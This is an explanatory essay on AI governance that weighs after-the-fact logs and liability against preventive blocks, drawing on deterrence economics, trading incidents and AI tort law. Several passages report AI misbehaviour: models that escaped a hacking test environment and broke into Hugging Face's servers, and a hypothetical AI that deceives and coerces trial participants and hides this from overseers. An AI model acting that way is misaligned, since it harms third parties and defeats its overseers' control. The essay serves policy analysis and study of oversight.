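# Accountability without prevention: can logs, attribution and liability replace the power to stop a harmful AI-assisted decision?

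## What it means for a decision to be recorded but not preventable

Under accountability without prevention, the people in charge of a decision can go ahead despite every warning, but a stored record lets others judge them afterwards. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now advise on decisions about money, machinery and pollution, and carry some of them out, and because software can easily log each step. Some people think this record is enough because regulators, shareholders and prosecutors can use it to punish bad decisions, and managers who expect this will restrain themselves. Others reply that punishment comes too late for irreversible harm, so someone must be able to stop the decision.

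Suppose a chemical firm uses an AI system to check its plans for releasing wastewater into a river. Another company, the developer, built the system, and the chemical firm is the deployer. The storage tanks are nearly full, the treatment unit is out of service, and the plant director plans to discharge untreated water overnight. The system forecasts a solvent concentration high enough to kill fish downstream and advises against the plan. The director types a reason ("tanks at capacity") and confirms, and the valves open. The record is the log of the information the system and the people around it received, and of what they advised, approved and did. It now contains the forecast, the advice, the director's name, the reason and the time, but the software had no way to keep the valves shut once the director confirmed.

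In a similar case, a trader at a bank enters an order that exceeds the desk's risk limit. An AI risk system warns against it, the trader overrides the warning, and the log records both the warning and the override. In both this case and the plant's, an override is a decision by an authorised person to go ahead against a system's warning or block. The bank loses money, which somebody can in principle pay back, but no payment can bring back the fish that died in the plant case.

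### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition fits the plant fairly well. The director is the actor, and the forum could be an environmental regulator, a criminal court or the firm's shareholders. They might ask why nobody hired tanker lorries, judge the answer poor, and respond with a fine, a prosecution or a dismissal.

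Bovens insists that accountability requires the possibility of sanctions, even if no one imposes them. Without that possibility, a person is merely handing over information. He also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because a firm can publish everything without any particular body having to examine it. A log therefore fails his test, however complete it is, if no forum can demand it or act on it.

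The definition does not require the forum to be able to stop the act. Bovens calls accountability "in nature retrospective" and treats it as one of several forms of control. Direct orders, financial incentives and laws also steer conduct, often beforehand, but they are not accountability because they do not work by making people explain themselves to a forum.

Bovens acknowledges that accountability and prevention overlap. Actors often anticipate a bad verdict and change course before it comes, so a retrospective procedure can affect decisions in advance. He also counts a veto among the possible consequences of accountability, since some forums can block or amend what the actor decided. An accountability arrangement can therefore include a power to stop decisions, but it doesn't have to, and the chemical firm's does not.

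There is a reasonable case for recording decisions rather than preventing them. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, describes two long-established ways to hold a machine to a goal: guarantee beforehand that it follows a stated rule, or keep records and audit them afterwards. Engineers mostly prefer the guarantee because they want to know a bridge's load limit before it collapses. But a guarantee needs a rule that can be written in advance, and Kroll argues that it falls short where rules are very complex, contested or in need of interpretation. In those cases, an overseer with good records can still tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones after the fact.

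When a firm records an AI system's actions without being able to block them, the reason is usually a choice about who should have authority, rather than a technical limit. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending messages or making payments rather than only producing text. They argue that we now need to ask whether an agent's actions remain answerable afterwards, as well as whether harmful ones can be prevented. In their tests, checking each action before execution and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds, so the same checkpoint can both record actions and refuse them. That figure covers only computing time. It excludes the cost of a plant standing idle because of a false alarm, which is the main point of dispute about blocks.

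### Preventing, detecting and correcting

Auditors sort controls by when they act. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rules for federal agencies, known as the Green Book, defines a preventive control as one meant to avoid an unintended event and a detective control as one meant to discover the event after it occurs and correct it in time. Under these standards, correction can address the event itself or the weakness in the process that led to it.

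At the plant, an interlock that keeps the valves shut above a set concentration would prevent the discharge, and a sensor downstream would detect it. Closing the valves and pumping out as much as possible would correct the event, and a new rule about weekend discharges would correct the process. The record is a form of detection, but it does less than the sensor because it changes nothing until somebody reads it. A shift supervisor who sees the override after ten minutes can still keep most of the water in the tank, while an inspector who finds it three months later can only correct the process.

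This is why GAO ties the value of a detective control to how quickly the problem is corrected. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) raises the same concern about outside audits of AI systems, which can delay a remedy while harm spreads if they come after deployment. In the Green Book, GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally the most cost-efficient. If managers judge prevention better but cannot implement it, which GAO expects to be rare, they should strengthen and speed up detection. Much of this guidance concerns fraud and improper payments, so applying it to a river is an analogy. The analogy probably understates the case for prevention, since an agency can at least try to recover a payment.

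GAO also says that controls that raise the chance of detection and prosecution can deter people who would otherwise misbehave. The opposite view rests on this point, since a record might in that way prevent harm without blocking anything.

### Soft stops and hard stops

A soft stop is a preventive control, either a warning or a block, that the person making the decision can override alone, usually by giving a reason. A hard stop is a block that this person cannot override alone. The chemical firm's warning was a soft stop.

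A trading error at Citigroup shows why the difference matters. The software was not an AI adviser and only checked orders against set limits, but the case has the same structure as the trading variant. On 2 May 2022 a trader at the bank's London subsidiary meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed a figure into the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the order produced 711 alerts in one pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time. Sixty-five of the alerts were hard blocks, and the rest were soft alerts, all of which the trader overrode.

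The Financial Conduct Authority, the second regulator on the case, found that the hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket (FCA (2024)). The soft stops did not hold back any of it. The remaining $196 billion went to the bank's execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader noticed and cancelled. A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that the firm's New York desk had such a block and the London desk did not. Two years after the event, the two regulators fined the bank a total of more than £61 million.

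The trader failed to take in the warnings rather than defying them. The FCA blames poor design, because the window let the trader dismiss every soft alert without scrolling down to read them. A log of an override shows that somebody clicked, but not whether that person weighed the warning.

Hospitals use the same terms for alerts in prescribing and ordering software, but there is less agreement about what they mean. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of such software, a soft stop lets the physician continue after giving a reason, and a hard stop aims to prevent the order. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* says that a hard stop may yield after a significant step, such as a call to a pharmacist. That is still a hard stop by the definition above, because a second person has to take part. But *Implementation of mandatory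 opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies "hard-stop" to any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on. If the prescriber can respond with a simple "yes", the alert is a soft stop by the definition above. Findings about "hard stops" may therefore include alerts that the prescriber can dismiss alone.

### Who holds the power to stop

People who call for a power to stop can mean different things, one of which is a block in the system itself. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), all affiliated with the software company Kyvvu, warn in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* against mistaking an instruction for a block. Telling an AI agent never to email customer data without approval makes the email less likely, while taking away its permission to send email makes it impossible. For the same reason, instructing an AI system to refuse dangerous discharges is weaker than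 putting an interlock on the valves.

Not every rule is suited to enforcement by blocking an action. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) proposes four conditions for using a block: the event must be observable before it happens, the rule must be definite enough to apply, the interruption must be tolerable, and later review must come too late. The discharge plan meets three of these, since the plan is visible before the valves open, a permit can set a definite concentration, and a review on Monday would be too late to save the fish. The interruption may not be tolerable, because full tanks could overflow.

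A manager's power to halt an AI system protects against misbehavior by the system but not by the manager. If the system ran the valves and opened the wrong one, the director could shut it down. When the director is the one who wants the valves open, the halt button offers no protection because the director controls it.

Outsiders can also hold the power to stop a decision, such as a regulator that suspends a permit, a court that issues an injunction, or an exchange that rejects an order. An earlier Citigroup incident, in May 2018, shows that outside stops can be crude. A client wanted to move a shareholding to the bank, which required a purchase and an equal sale at the same closing price. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted the first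 part before the closing auction ended. They noticed the rejected sale only after the auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The limit worked as intended on each order, but the harm occurred because only one side of a balanced trade went through.

These powers address two different human failures, which discussions of "human oversight" tend to conflate. In one, the director overrides a sound warning from the machine, and the remedy is to limit what the human can do alone. In the other, the machine acts wrongly and the human does not stop it, so the remedy is to give the human more power, or more time and better information. A reform aimed at one failure can make the other worse. For example, an interlock that no one on site can lift protects against a reckless director, but it is dangerous when the forecast is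 wrong and the tanks are about to burst.

The 2022 incident had elements of both failures. After the trader overrode the warnings, the algorithm sent alerts on 284 orders, each above $25 million, and the team covering for absent colleagues reacted to none of them. The trader cancelled the order about fifteen minutes after entering it. The fit is imperfect because the algorithm was correctly executing a mistaken instruction. Still, an override puts a name and a time in the log, whereas a failure to halt may leave only an unanswered alert, and a forum then has to work out who should have been watching. Requiring a human to approve each step does not solve the problem either. Kaptein and colleagues note that a reviewer with too many requests and too little time may approve them without real scrutiny.

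### The question, and where the two views part

The dispute is over which harms allow later accountability to replace the power to stop a decision. It can do so in two ways. The prospect of being called to account may deter the director, so the discharge never happens, or someone may repair the damage afterwards. If neither happens, accountability may still lead to punishment for the guilty and lessons for the industry, but it has not replaced the power to stop.

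Lawyers distinguish ex ante controls, such as permits and hard stops, which act before the harm, from ex post liability, a duty to pay or be punished after it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, observe that liability has elements of both, since it compensates victims and also gives firms a reason to avoid harming them. They think prevention is more valuable where harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for a remedy, but they concede that it requires lawmakers to predict the harm and may lead them to forbid too much. That leaves open how much any particular record, forum or block can achieve, and the two views differ on five points.

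- Whether the record is good enough. A forum must be able to establish what the system advised, what the director knew and who approved the plan. Nian and colleagues show that a single missing field can make it impossible to decide whether anyone broke a rule, however many events the log contains.
- Whether forums act. A regulator may lack staff, shareholders may have profited from the discharge, and a prosecutor may never open the file.
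- Whether the prospect deters. The director has to expect the consequences and care about them on the Friday evening when the tanks are full.
- Whether anyone can repair the harm. If so, deterrence can fail now and then without disaster. If not, a single failure is final.
- Whether stops work. A weak record looks better if the alternative is a block that people evade or that causes damage of its own.

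Most of the evidence here comes from human decisions and older software, so applying it to AI systems takes some inference. This is also true of the evidence on stops, much of which comes from medicine. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts, which counts against relying on soft stops. It also describes an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays in patients' treatment.

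## The case for allowing the override and holding people to account

Defenders of the override point out that mistaken blocks also cause harm, as when a nearly hard stop delayed patients' treatment. The people handling the case are often the first to see the mistake. Defenders would leave the decision to them, keep a record of it, and hold them or their firm liable if they had no good reason to override the block.

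### Why a person should have the last word

At the chemical plant, the AI system forecasts a solvent concentration from the data it receives. The director may know something missing from that data, such as that a sensor has read too high since Tuesday, or that a tank wall is cracked and the choice is between a controlled discharge tonight and an uncontrolled one tomorrow. Nobody can list all such exceptions in advance, which is why Kroll prefers records to guarantees where a rule is hard to state.

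AI advice can also be badly wrong. New York City launched the MyCity chatbot to explain its rules to business owners. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the chatbot told them they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips and fire staff for reporting sexual harassment. Those errors allowed unlawful conduct, but a system that misreads the law this badly could also forbid something lawful. If business owners couldn't override it, they would have to find whoever controls the block and ask them to lift it.

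Whoever controls the block has a good deal of power and may not have to answer for how they use it. If the developer sets the concentration above which the valves stay shut, it decides for every plant that buys the system how much risk of an overflow to accept to protect a river. Its engineers will not be in the control room when the tanks fill, and if the tanks burst, the regulator will probably question the director first. In Bovens's terms, the director is accountable, while the engineers have control without accountability. With an override, the person who has the power to decide also has to answer for the decision.

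This objection has limited force, because a regulator could also require the developer to log and defend its choice of threshold. It does count against a block whose designers never have to explain their choices.

Harvard Magazine also describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to judge AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them. They compare a risky system under human control to a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an accountable owner. An AI adviser would presumably belong in that class if every override were attributed to a named person.

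### What a logged override proves

Fault often depends on what the defendant knew. Without the AI system, a prosecutor would have to work out from emails and memories whether the director realised the water was toxic, and the director could say that nobody had calculated the risk. The system's logged forecast rules out that excuse.

Lu (2026) writes in *Is your AI a witness for the defense or prosecution?* that companies' behaviour used to be hard to trace because it depended on human discretion and scattered records. AI systems now keep outputs, overrides and incident histories that make the pattern easier to reconstruct. He describes a European bank whose monitoring software showed that a new credit model was declining more applicants from poorer neighbourhoods, which the bank had just promised regulators it would support. Once executives had seen the software's chart, they could no longer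 claim ignorance. However, Lu does not think the record is enough, and he also wants someone to have real authority to stop a launch.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay point out, in a white paper summarised in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, that courts infer intent from conduct and that the law can attribute employees' knowledge to their organisation. A plaintiff may therefore be able to use the director's click against the company, which has more money than the director.

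Proof of knowledge can also raise the penalty. American courts can award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, but established doctrine requires malice or recklessness. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil expects plaintiffs to struggle to prove either in most cases of AI harm. Proving it should be easier against a director who read a specific forecast and opened the valves anyway.

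However, to establish fault, a court must usually find that going ahead was unreasonable, as well as that the person knew of the risk. With a cracked tank, going ahead may have been reasonable. A logged override also doesn't prove that anyone read the warning, as the Citigroup case showed.

An incident in July 2026 shows that negligence can be hard to prove even when a decision is well documented. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when the models escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a blog post, OpenAI documented its decision to reduce the safeguards. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil still thinks a negligence claim could be quite difficult, because the decision may have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew and the benefits of such a test.

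### How the prospect of a penalty changes a decision

The claim that a record can prevent harm without blocking anything rests on an economic theory of deterrence. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people break a rule if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Offenders need not have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

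p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the probability of conviction, and U converts money into utility.

Raising either the probability of conviction (p) or the size of the penalty (f) makes the offence less attractive. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of p and f matters, so a 10 per cent chance of a $10 million fine deters as much as a certain fine of $1 million. Someone who likes risk responds more to a rise in p than to an equal percentage rise in f. Judges commonly believe that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and Becker observes that offenders must on balance like risk if the judges are right. That would favour logging, since a record mainly raises the chance of a conviction.

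Governments normally have to spend more on police, judges and juries to raise the chance of conviction. Becker thinks this may explain why eighteenth- and nineteenth-century governments in English-speaking countries convicted few offenders and punished them harshly. He notes that techniques such as fingerprinting and wiretapping make convictions cheaper. An automatic log would do the same, although someone would still have to read it.

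If catching offenders cost nothing, Becker would set the fine equal to the harm that one more offence causes. This would not eliminate offences, but people would commit them only when they gained more than others lost. When catching offenders is costly, the fine should cover that cost too. This supports allowing the override, because a firm that has to pay for the harm can still make a discharge whose benefits exceed the harm, whereas an interlock blocks that discharge along with the others. The argument depends on someone being able to put a fair price on the harm, which is hard to do for a dead river.

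Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, applies similar reasoning to accidents. A firm in his model chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more on care, and h is the harm an accident would do. q is the chance that victims sue, and y is the firm's assets, which limit what it can pay. The best level of spending for society instead minimises x + p(x) × h. The two sums are equal when victims always sue and the firm can always pay in full. The firm then spends on care until an extra dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm. If victims sometimes fail to sue, or the firm cannot pay in full, it spends too little.

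In this example with invented figures, the chemical firm has enough money to pay any award. Treating the water would cost $6 million and cut the chance of a $100 million spill from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to $2 million, so the treatment is worth $8 million to society. Its value to the firm depends on how often a court would make it pay. Shavell's q covers only the chance that victims sue, but a record can also help them win, so the table uses the chance that they sue and win.

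| Chance that the firm has to pay | Expected bill without treatment | Expected bill with treatment | Saving from treatment | Decision at a cost of $6m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10m | $2m | $8m | Treats |
| 80% | $8m | $1.6m | $6.4m | Treats |
| 75% | $7.5m | $1.5m | $6m | Indifferent |
| 50% | $5m | $1m | $4m | Does not treat |

If the record raises the chance from 50 to 80 per cent, the firm treats the water even though nobody can force it to. Whether real managers calculate like this is an empirical question.

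The size of that rise depends on why firms escaped liability before. Shavell gives several reasons that apply to pollution: the harm may be hard to trace, take many years to appear, or be spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue. A log of the discharge can help trace the harm and prove what the director knew, but it doesn't make a lawsuit worthwhile for ten thousand anglers who have each lost $50.

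### Making up for the cases that escape

If half the cases escape punishment, a court can also restore the incentive by doubling the damages in the other half. Economists call this the multiplier principle. *Deterrence and Damages* defines the ideal penalty as the harm divided by the probability of punishment, so a violation with a 25 per cent chance of punishment should carry a penalty of four times the harm. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) applies the same multiplier to punitive damages.

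At the plant, a 50 per cent chance of a $200 million award brings the expected bill back to $10 million without treatment and $2 million with it, so the firm again saves $8 million by treating the water. A weak record might therefore be good enough if awards were large, although a larger award is more likely to exceed what a firm can pay.

To set the multiplier, the court has to estimate how many cases never reach it. The simple formula also assumes that the chance of punishment does not depend on how careful the firm was, and a good log could make that false. Suppose a firm that treats its water can use the log to show that it heeded the warning, so it has to pay after only 20 per cent of its spills. With damages still doubled, its expected bill after treatment falls to $0.8 million, and its saving from treatment rises to $9.2 million. The firm would then be willing to spend $9 million on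 a treatment that is worth only $8 million to society.

### Judging the risk before or after the harm

A regulator could order every plant to install treatment, but in Shavell's model the regulator knows only how the risks vary across firms, while each firm knows how much harm it could do. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for all firms, which makes the safer ones spend too much and lets the more dangerous ones spend too little.

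In Shavell's numerical example, possible harms range evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than the standard when parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of facing a suit, and also when they have $70,000 and a 65 per cent chance. At $60,000 and 50 per cent, the standard does better. In this invented example, liability can therefore outperform a uniform rule even when parties cannot pay for the largest harms and may not be sued.

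Combining regulation with liability worked best in the first two cases. The regulator could lower the required spending to $70 and $76 because the threat of liability made the riskier parties spend more than the minimum. In the third case, liability was too weak to add anything. In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to be "directly constrained in important ways". His model supports the deterrence argument, but he would not leave the chemical firm to liability alone.

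Weil is more confident in the courts. His 2024 article answers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability for AI mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation is in place. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk needs an estimate of that risk. Regulators have to make that estimate before a system has failed, whereas a jury makes it afterwards, when it can learn from how the system went wrong and hear experts from both sides.

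Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call liability "fact-bound" for this reason. They add that liability requires less political agreement than a rule that imposes immediate costs on companies, because companies pay only if the disputed risk materialises. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, uses the same argument against a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules. He also argues that approving a system in advance gives its maker little reason to keep improving its safety, whereas liability continues for as long as people use the system.

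The jury's extra knowledge comes too late to inform the original decision. The jury can use it to match the award to the risk, but the firm has to rely on its own estimate when it decides. A firm that sincerely underestimates the danger will not expect a trial, so the prospect of one will not deter it. Juries may also overestimate the risk, because a spill can look more predictable after it has happened. The record helps both sides here because it preserves the forecast made before anyone knew the outcome.

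### Charging for near misses

Compensation cannot deter a harm if the damages would be too large to collect. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. He argues that beyond that point the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get.

His solution is to make companies pay for large risks that small accidents reveal. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug makes participants seriously ill, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That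 risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

The punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to allow such high multiples. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article, he says there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. He thinks state courts have the power to allow this and to change the requirement of malice or recklessness, but he considers legislation more likely.

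Punitive damages can cover the harm from a catastrophe only if small accidents are common enough. A 0.2 per cent risk means one catastrophe in every 500 deployments. If each deployment leads to a lawsuit like the one over the drug trial, 500 payments of $2 billion would cover the $1 trillion of harm. If there are only ten lawsuits for each catastrophe, each payment would have to be $100 billion. Weil argues more generally in *Your AI Breaks It?* that with 1,000 "warning shots" per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but that with only ten they are unlikely to be enough.

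Weil aims his proposal at developers who deploy systems that nobody can fully control. It may suit the director who overrides a sound warning better, because the log could already contain the number that is hardest to estimate. Suppose the plant's AI system had forecast a 1 per cent chance that the solvent would reach a city's water supply and cause $5 billion of damage, far more than the firm is worth. The director goes ahead, and only some fish die. A court that accepted Weil's approach could start from the forecast and add $50 million to the compensation.

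Weil would combine these damages with strict liability, which makes a defendant pay however careful it was. The law already applies this rule to people who blast with explosives or keep wild animals. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still impose a large risk on others. Ordinary negligence might work well enough if everyone agreed on what careful conduct was. In the plant example, a firm that treated its water would then owe nothing after a spill, and it would choose treatment as long as it faced more than a 60 per cent chance of having to pay if it left the water untreated.

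Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Even if it makes AI safer than negligence liability would, those people are worse off if their cost of insuring against injury rises by more than the extra safety is worth.

After the Hugging Face attack, Weil again argued for strict liability. The damage was modest and OpenAI could pay for it, but he noted that the models might have attacked critical infrastructure instead. He wanted courts to consider punitive damages in such cases, though he acknowledged that the uninsurable risk here may have been small. Weil also supported bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make someone liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. If neither the user nor any firm that modified the system intended the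 conduct or was negligent, the developer would have to pay.

### The insurance requirement and its limits

Managers who think their system is harmless will not worry about paying damages. Weil would therefore require AI companies to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A company could not deploy its system if it could neither find affordable cover nor persuade its investors to set aside enough capital. This gives the insurer, a more cautious party, a say before any harm occurs. The requirement was still part of his framework for a February talk announced in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). By July he wanted it to apply from a company's first internal use of a system, because the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test.

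Weil admits that this is a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. It also lets insurers block deployment, and they may do so more often than he intends. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an April report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. If insurers refused to sell the cover that lawmakers require, only companies rich enough to insure themselves could deploy AI.

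Weil also concedes that liability cannot deal with some harms. Nobody could sue over AI-generated political misinformation, for example, or over a company publishing research that pushes its rivals to release unsafe products. Developers might move abroad, and governments are less sensitive than companies to the threat of damages. Liability also does little to encourage safety research that benefits everyone, so he would fund that research with prizes and subsidies.

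Punitive damages for small accidents might even lead companies to eliminate those accidents without reducing the danger of a large one. To prevent this, Weil would tie the damages to how closely the two risks are connected. A company would pay most when the measures that would have prevented the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

Weil says that if warning shots turn out to be rare, society may need to require approval before deployment, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. The plant would face the same problem if its first serious discharge destroyed the fishery, because there would have been no smaller spill to sue over beforehand.

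## The case for a power to stop the decision

Supporters of a power to stop the decision argue that the case for allowing the override relies too heavily on firms paying for the harm they do, because some firms cannot pay and some losses are permanent even if they do. They add that the threat of a lawsuit can lead a firm to avoid finding out about its own risks.

### When the firm cannot pay

A firm is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that a party with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 accident the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything it has.

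Suppose the chemical firm has only $50 million in assets. Treating the water still costs $6 million and still cuts the chance of a $100 million spill from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. But the firm can lose at most $50 million, so treatment reduces its expected loss by only 8 per cent of $50 million, or $4 million. The firm therefore does not treat the water, even if the record is perfect and it is certain to lose in court. Doubling the award would not help, since the firm cannot pay even the original $100 million. It would need more than $75 million in assets before treatment was worth the money.

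Such a firm may take too little care, and it may also run a plant that should not exist. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear power station capable of causing billions of dollars of losses. The utility compares its profits with the $100 million it could lose, and the rest of the risk falls on other people.

The size of the problem depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, treating the water only makes the chemical firm less likely to have to pay. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so treatment removes all of its expected bill, which is 10 per cent of its assets. The firm would then treat the water if it had more than $60 million. A firm with between $60 million and $75 million would treat it under negligence but not under strict liability, the rule that Weil prefers. The firm with $50 million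 would not treat it under either rule.

Shavell's ranking of the two rules depends on the assumption that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking when care costs money, as water treatment does. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle which rule suits a firm with few assets.

A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy insurance. If the chemical firm bought $100 million of cover, half of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave with the victims. Lawmakers can require firms to have insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines both remedies. But such rules may also shut out small firms whose activities are worthwhile.

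### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Families sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to their teenage children's suicides or self-harm. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the company and Google, which had a licensing deal with it, agreed in early 2026 to settle several of these cases. In October, short of money, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. It hoped to use the bankruptcy to resolve the remaining lawsuits and the investigations by American states and foreign regulators together.

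On 2 December Character.ai announced that it would sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and license technology to Disney for $20 million. A judge still had to approve both deals, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Together they would raise about $45 million in cash for everyone with a claim on the company.

Disney had meanwhile hired 66 of the company's 86 employees. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish news report, puts Disney's expected payments to them at $180 million over three years, about four times the cash from the two sales. Representatives of 41 states objected that the hiring had made it harder for other buyers to bid. Much of an AI firm's value lies in its staff, who can move to another company while the legal claims remain against the original firm. The claimants may still have some recourse,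 because the judge did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

A court can hold an AI firm fully to account and still find little money to collect. The lawsuits were only part of the reason the company went bankrupt. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing power and staff. The bankruptcy does not show that the company had taken less care because it had few assets.

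The largest AI developers have far more money, but they may also cause far more harm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has drafted a bill to make these developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Yet its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns of failures on a scale that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". A developer probably couldn't absorb them either, in which case strict liability could not make it pay more than its assets were worth.

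### The value of waiting

A rich firm might pay for all the damage and still destroy something that nobody can replace. If people may later learn more about what they stand to lose, they have a reason to delay the decision.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve a project that would bring a benefit of 10 and destroy a wetland. The wetland is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16, and nobody yet knows which. Its average worth is 8, so approving the project now brings an expected gain of 10 − 8 = 2 compared with leaving the wetland alone. A regulator who looked only at averages would approve.

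But suppose the regulator can wait, at a cost of 1, and learn what the wetland is worth. If it is worth 0, the regulator approves the project and gains 10. If it is worth 16, the regulator refuses and gains nothing. The two values are equally likely, so waiting is worth half of 10 minus the cost of 1, which is 4. Approving now is worth only 2.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained this advantage, which economists call quasi-option value. Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" that year. It arises because the regulator can still approve the project next year after refusing it today, but cannot bring the wetland back after approving it. The advantage exists even without any dislike of risk, since the regulator in the example simply compares averages. If builders could restore the wetland for free, giving up only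 the project's benefit, the regulator could approve now and reverse the decision if the wetland proved valuable. Approving now would then be worth 5, and the regulator would have no reason to delay.

Liability can make a firm wait without anyone forbidding the project. Suppose the firm decides, keeps the benefit of 10, and must pay for the wetland afterwards. If it is certain to have to pay in full, it weighs the same figures as the regulator, so it also waits.

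Now suppose the firm will have only 3 left when the claim arrives, because it will have paid its profits to shareholders. Going ahead now is worth 10 less half of 3, or 8.5. Waiting is worth only 7.5, because the firm would destroy the wetland whatever it learned. Even if it learned the wetland was worth 16, it would gain 10 and pay only 3, so it has no reason to wait for the information.

In this example, the firm waits only if it can pay more than 12 of the 16. By the same arithmetic, a rich firm that may escape liability waits only if it expects to pay more than three times out of four. Full and certain liability can therefore lead a firm to the same decision as a regulator with a veto, but capped liability cannot.

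The court must also value the wetland correctly. If it can count only lost fishing income, it will value a wetland worth 16 at 5. This in effect caps liability at 5, even for a firm that could pay far more.

In the example, the chance to learn is worth 3, so a regulator should approve at once if waiting would lose more than that or reveal nothing. At the chemical plant, the tanks are nearly full, and a long delay could end in an uncontrolled discharge. The argument for waiting is stronger for decisions that people can postpone with little loss, such as clearing a forest. It may also apply to publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because nobody can recall them once others have made copies.

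### How liability can discourage firms from looking for risks

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) combines the argument about firms that cannot pay damages with one about how liability affects their search for risks. He defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits against the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's leading AI systems. But he concludes that no liability rule is enough by itself and that rules applying before harm occurs are urgently needed.

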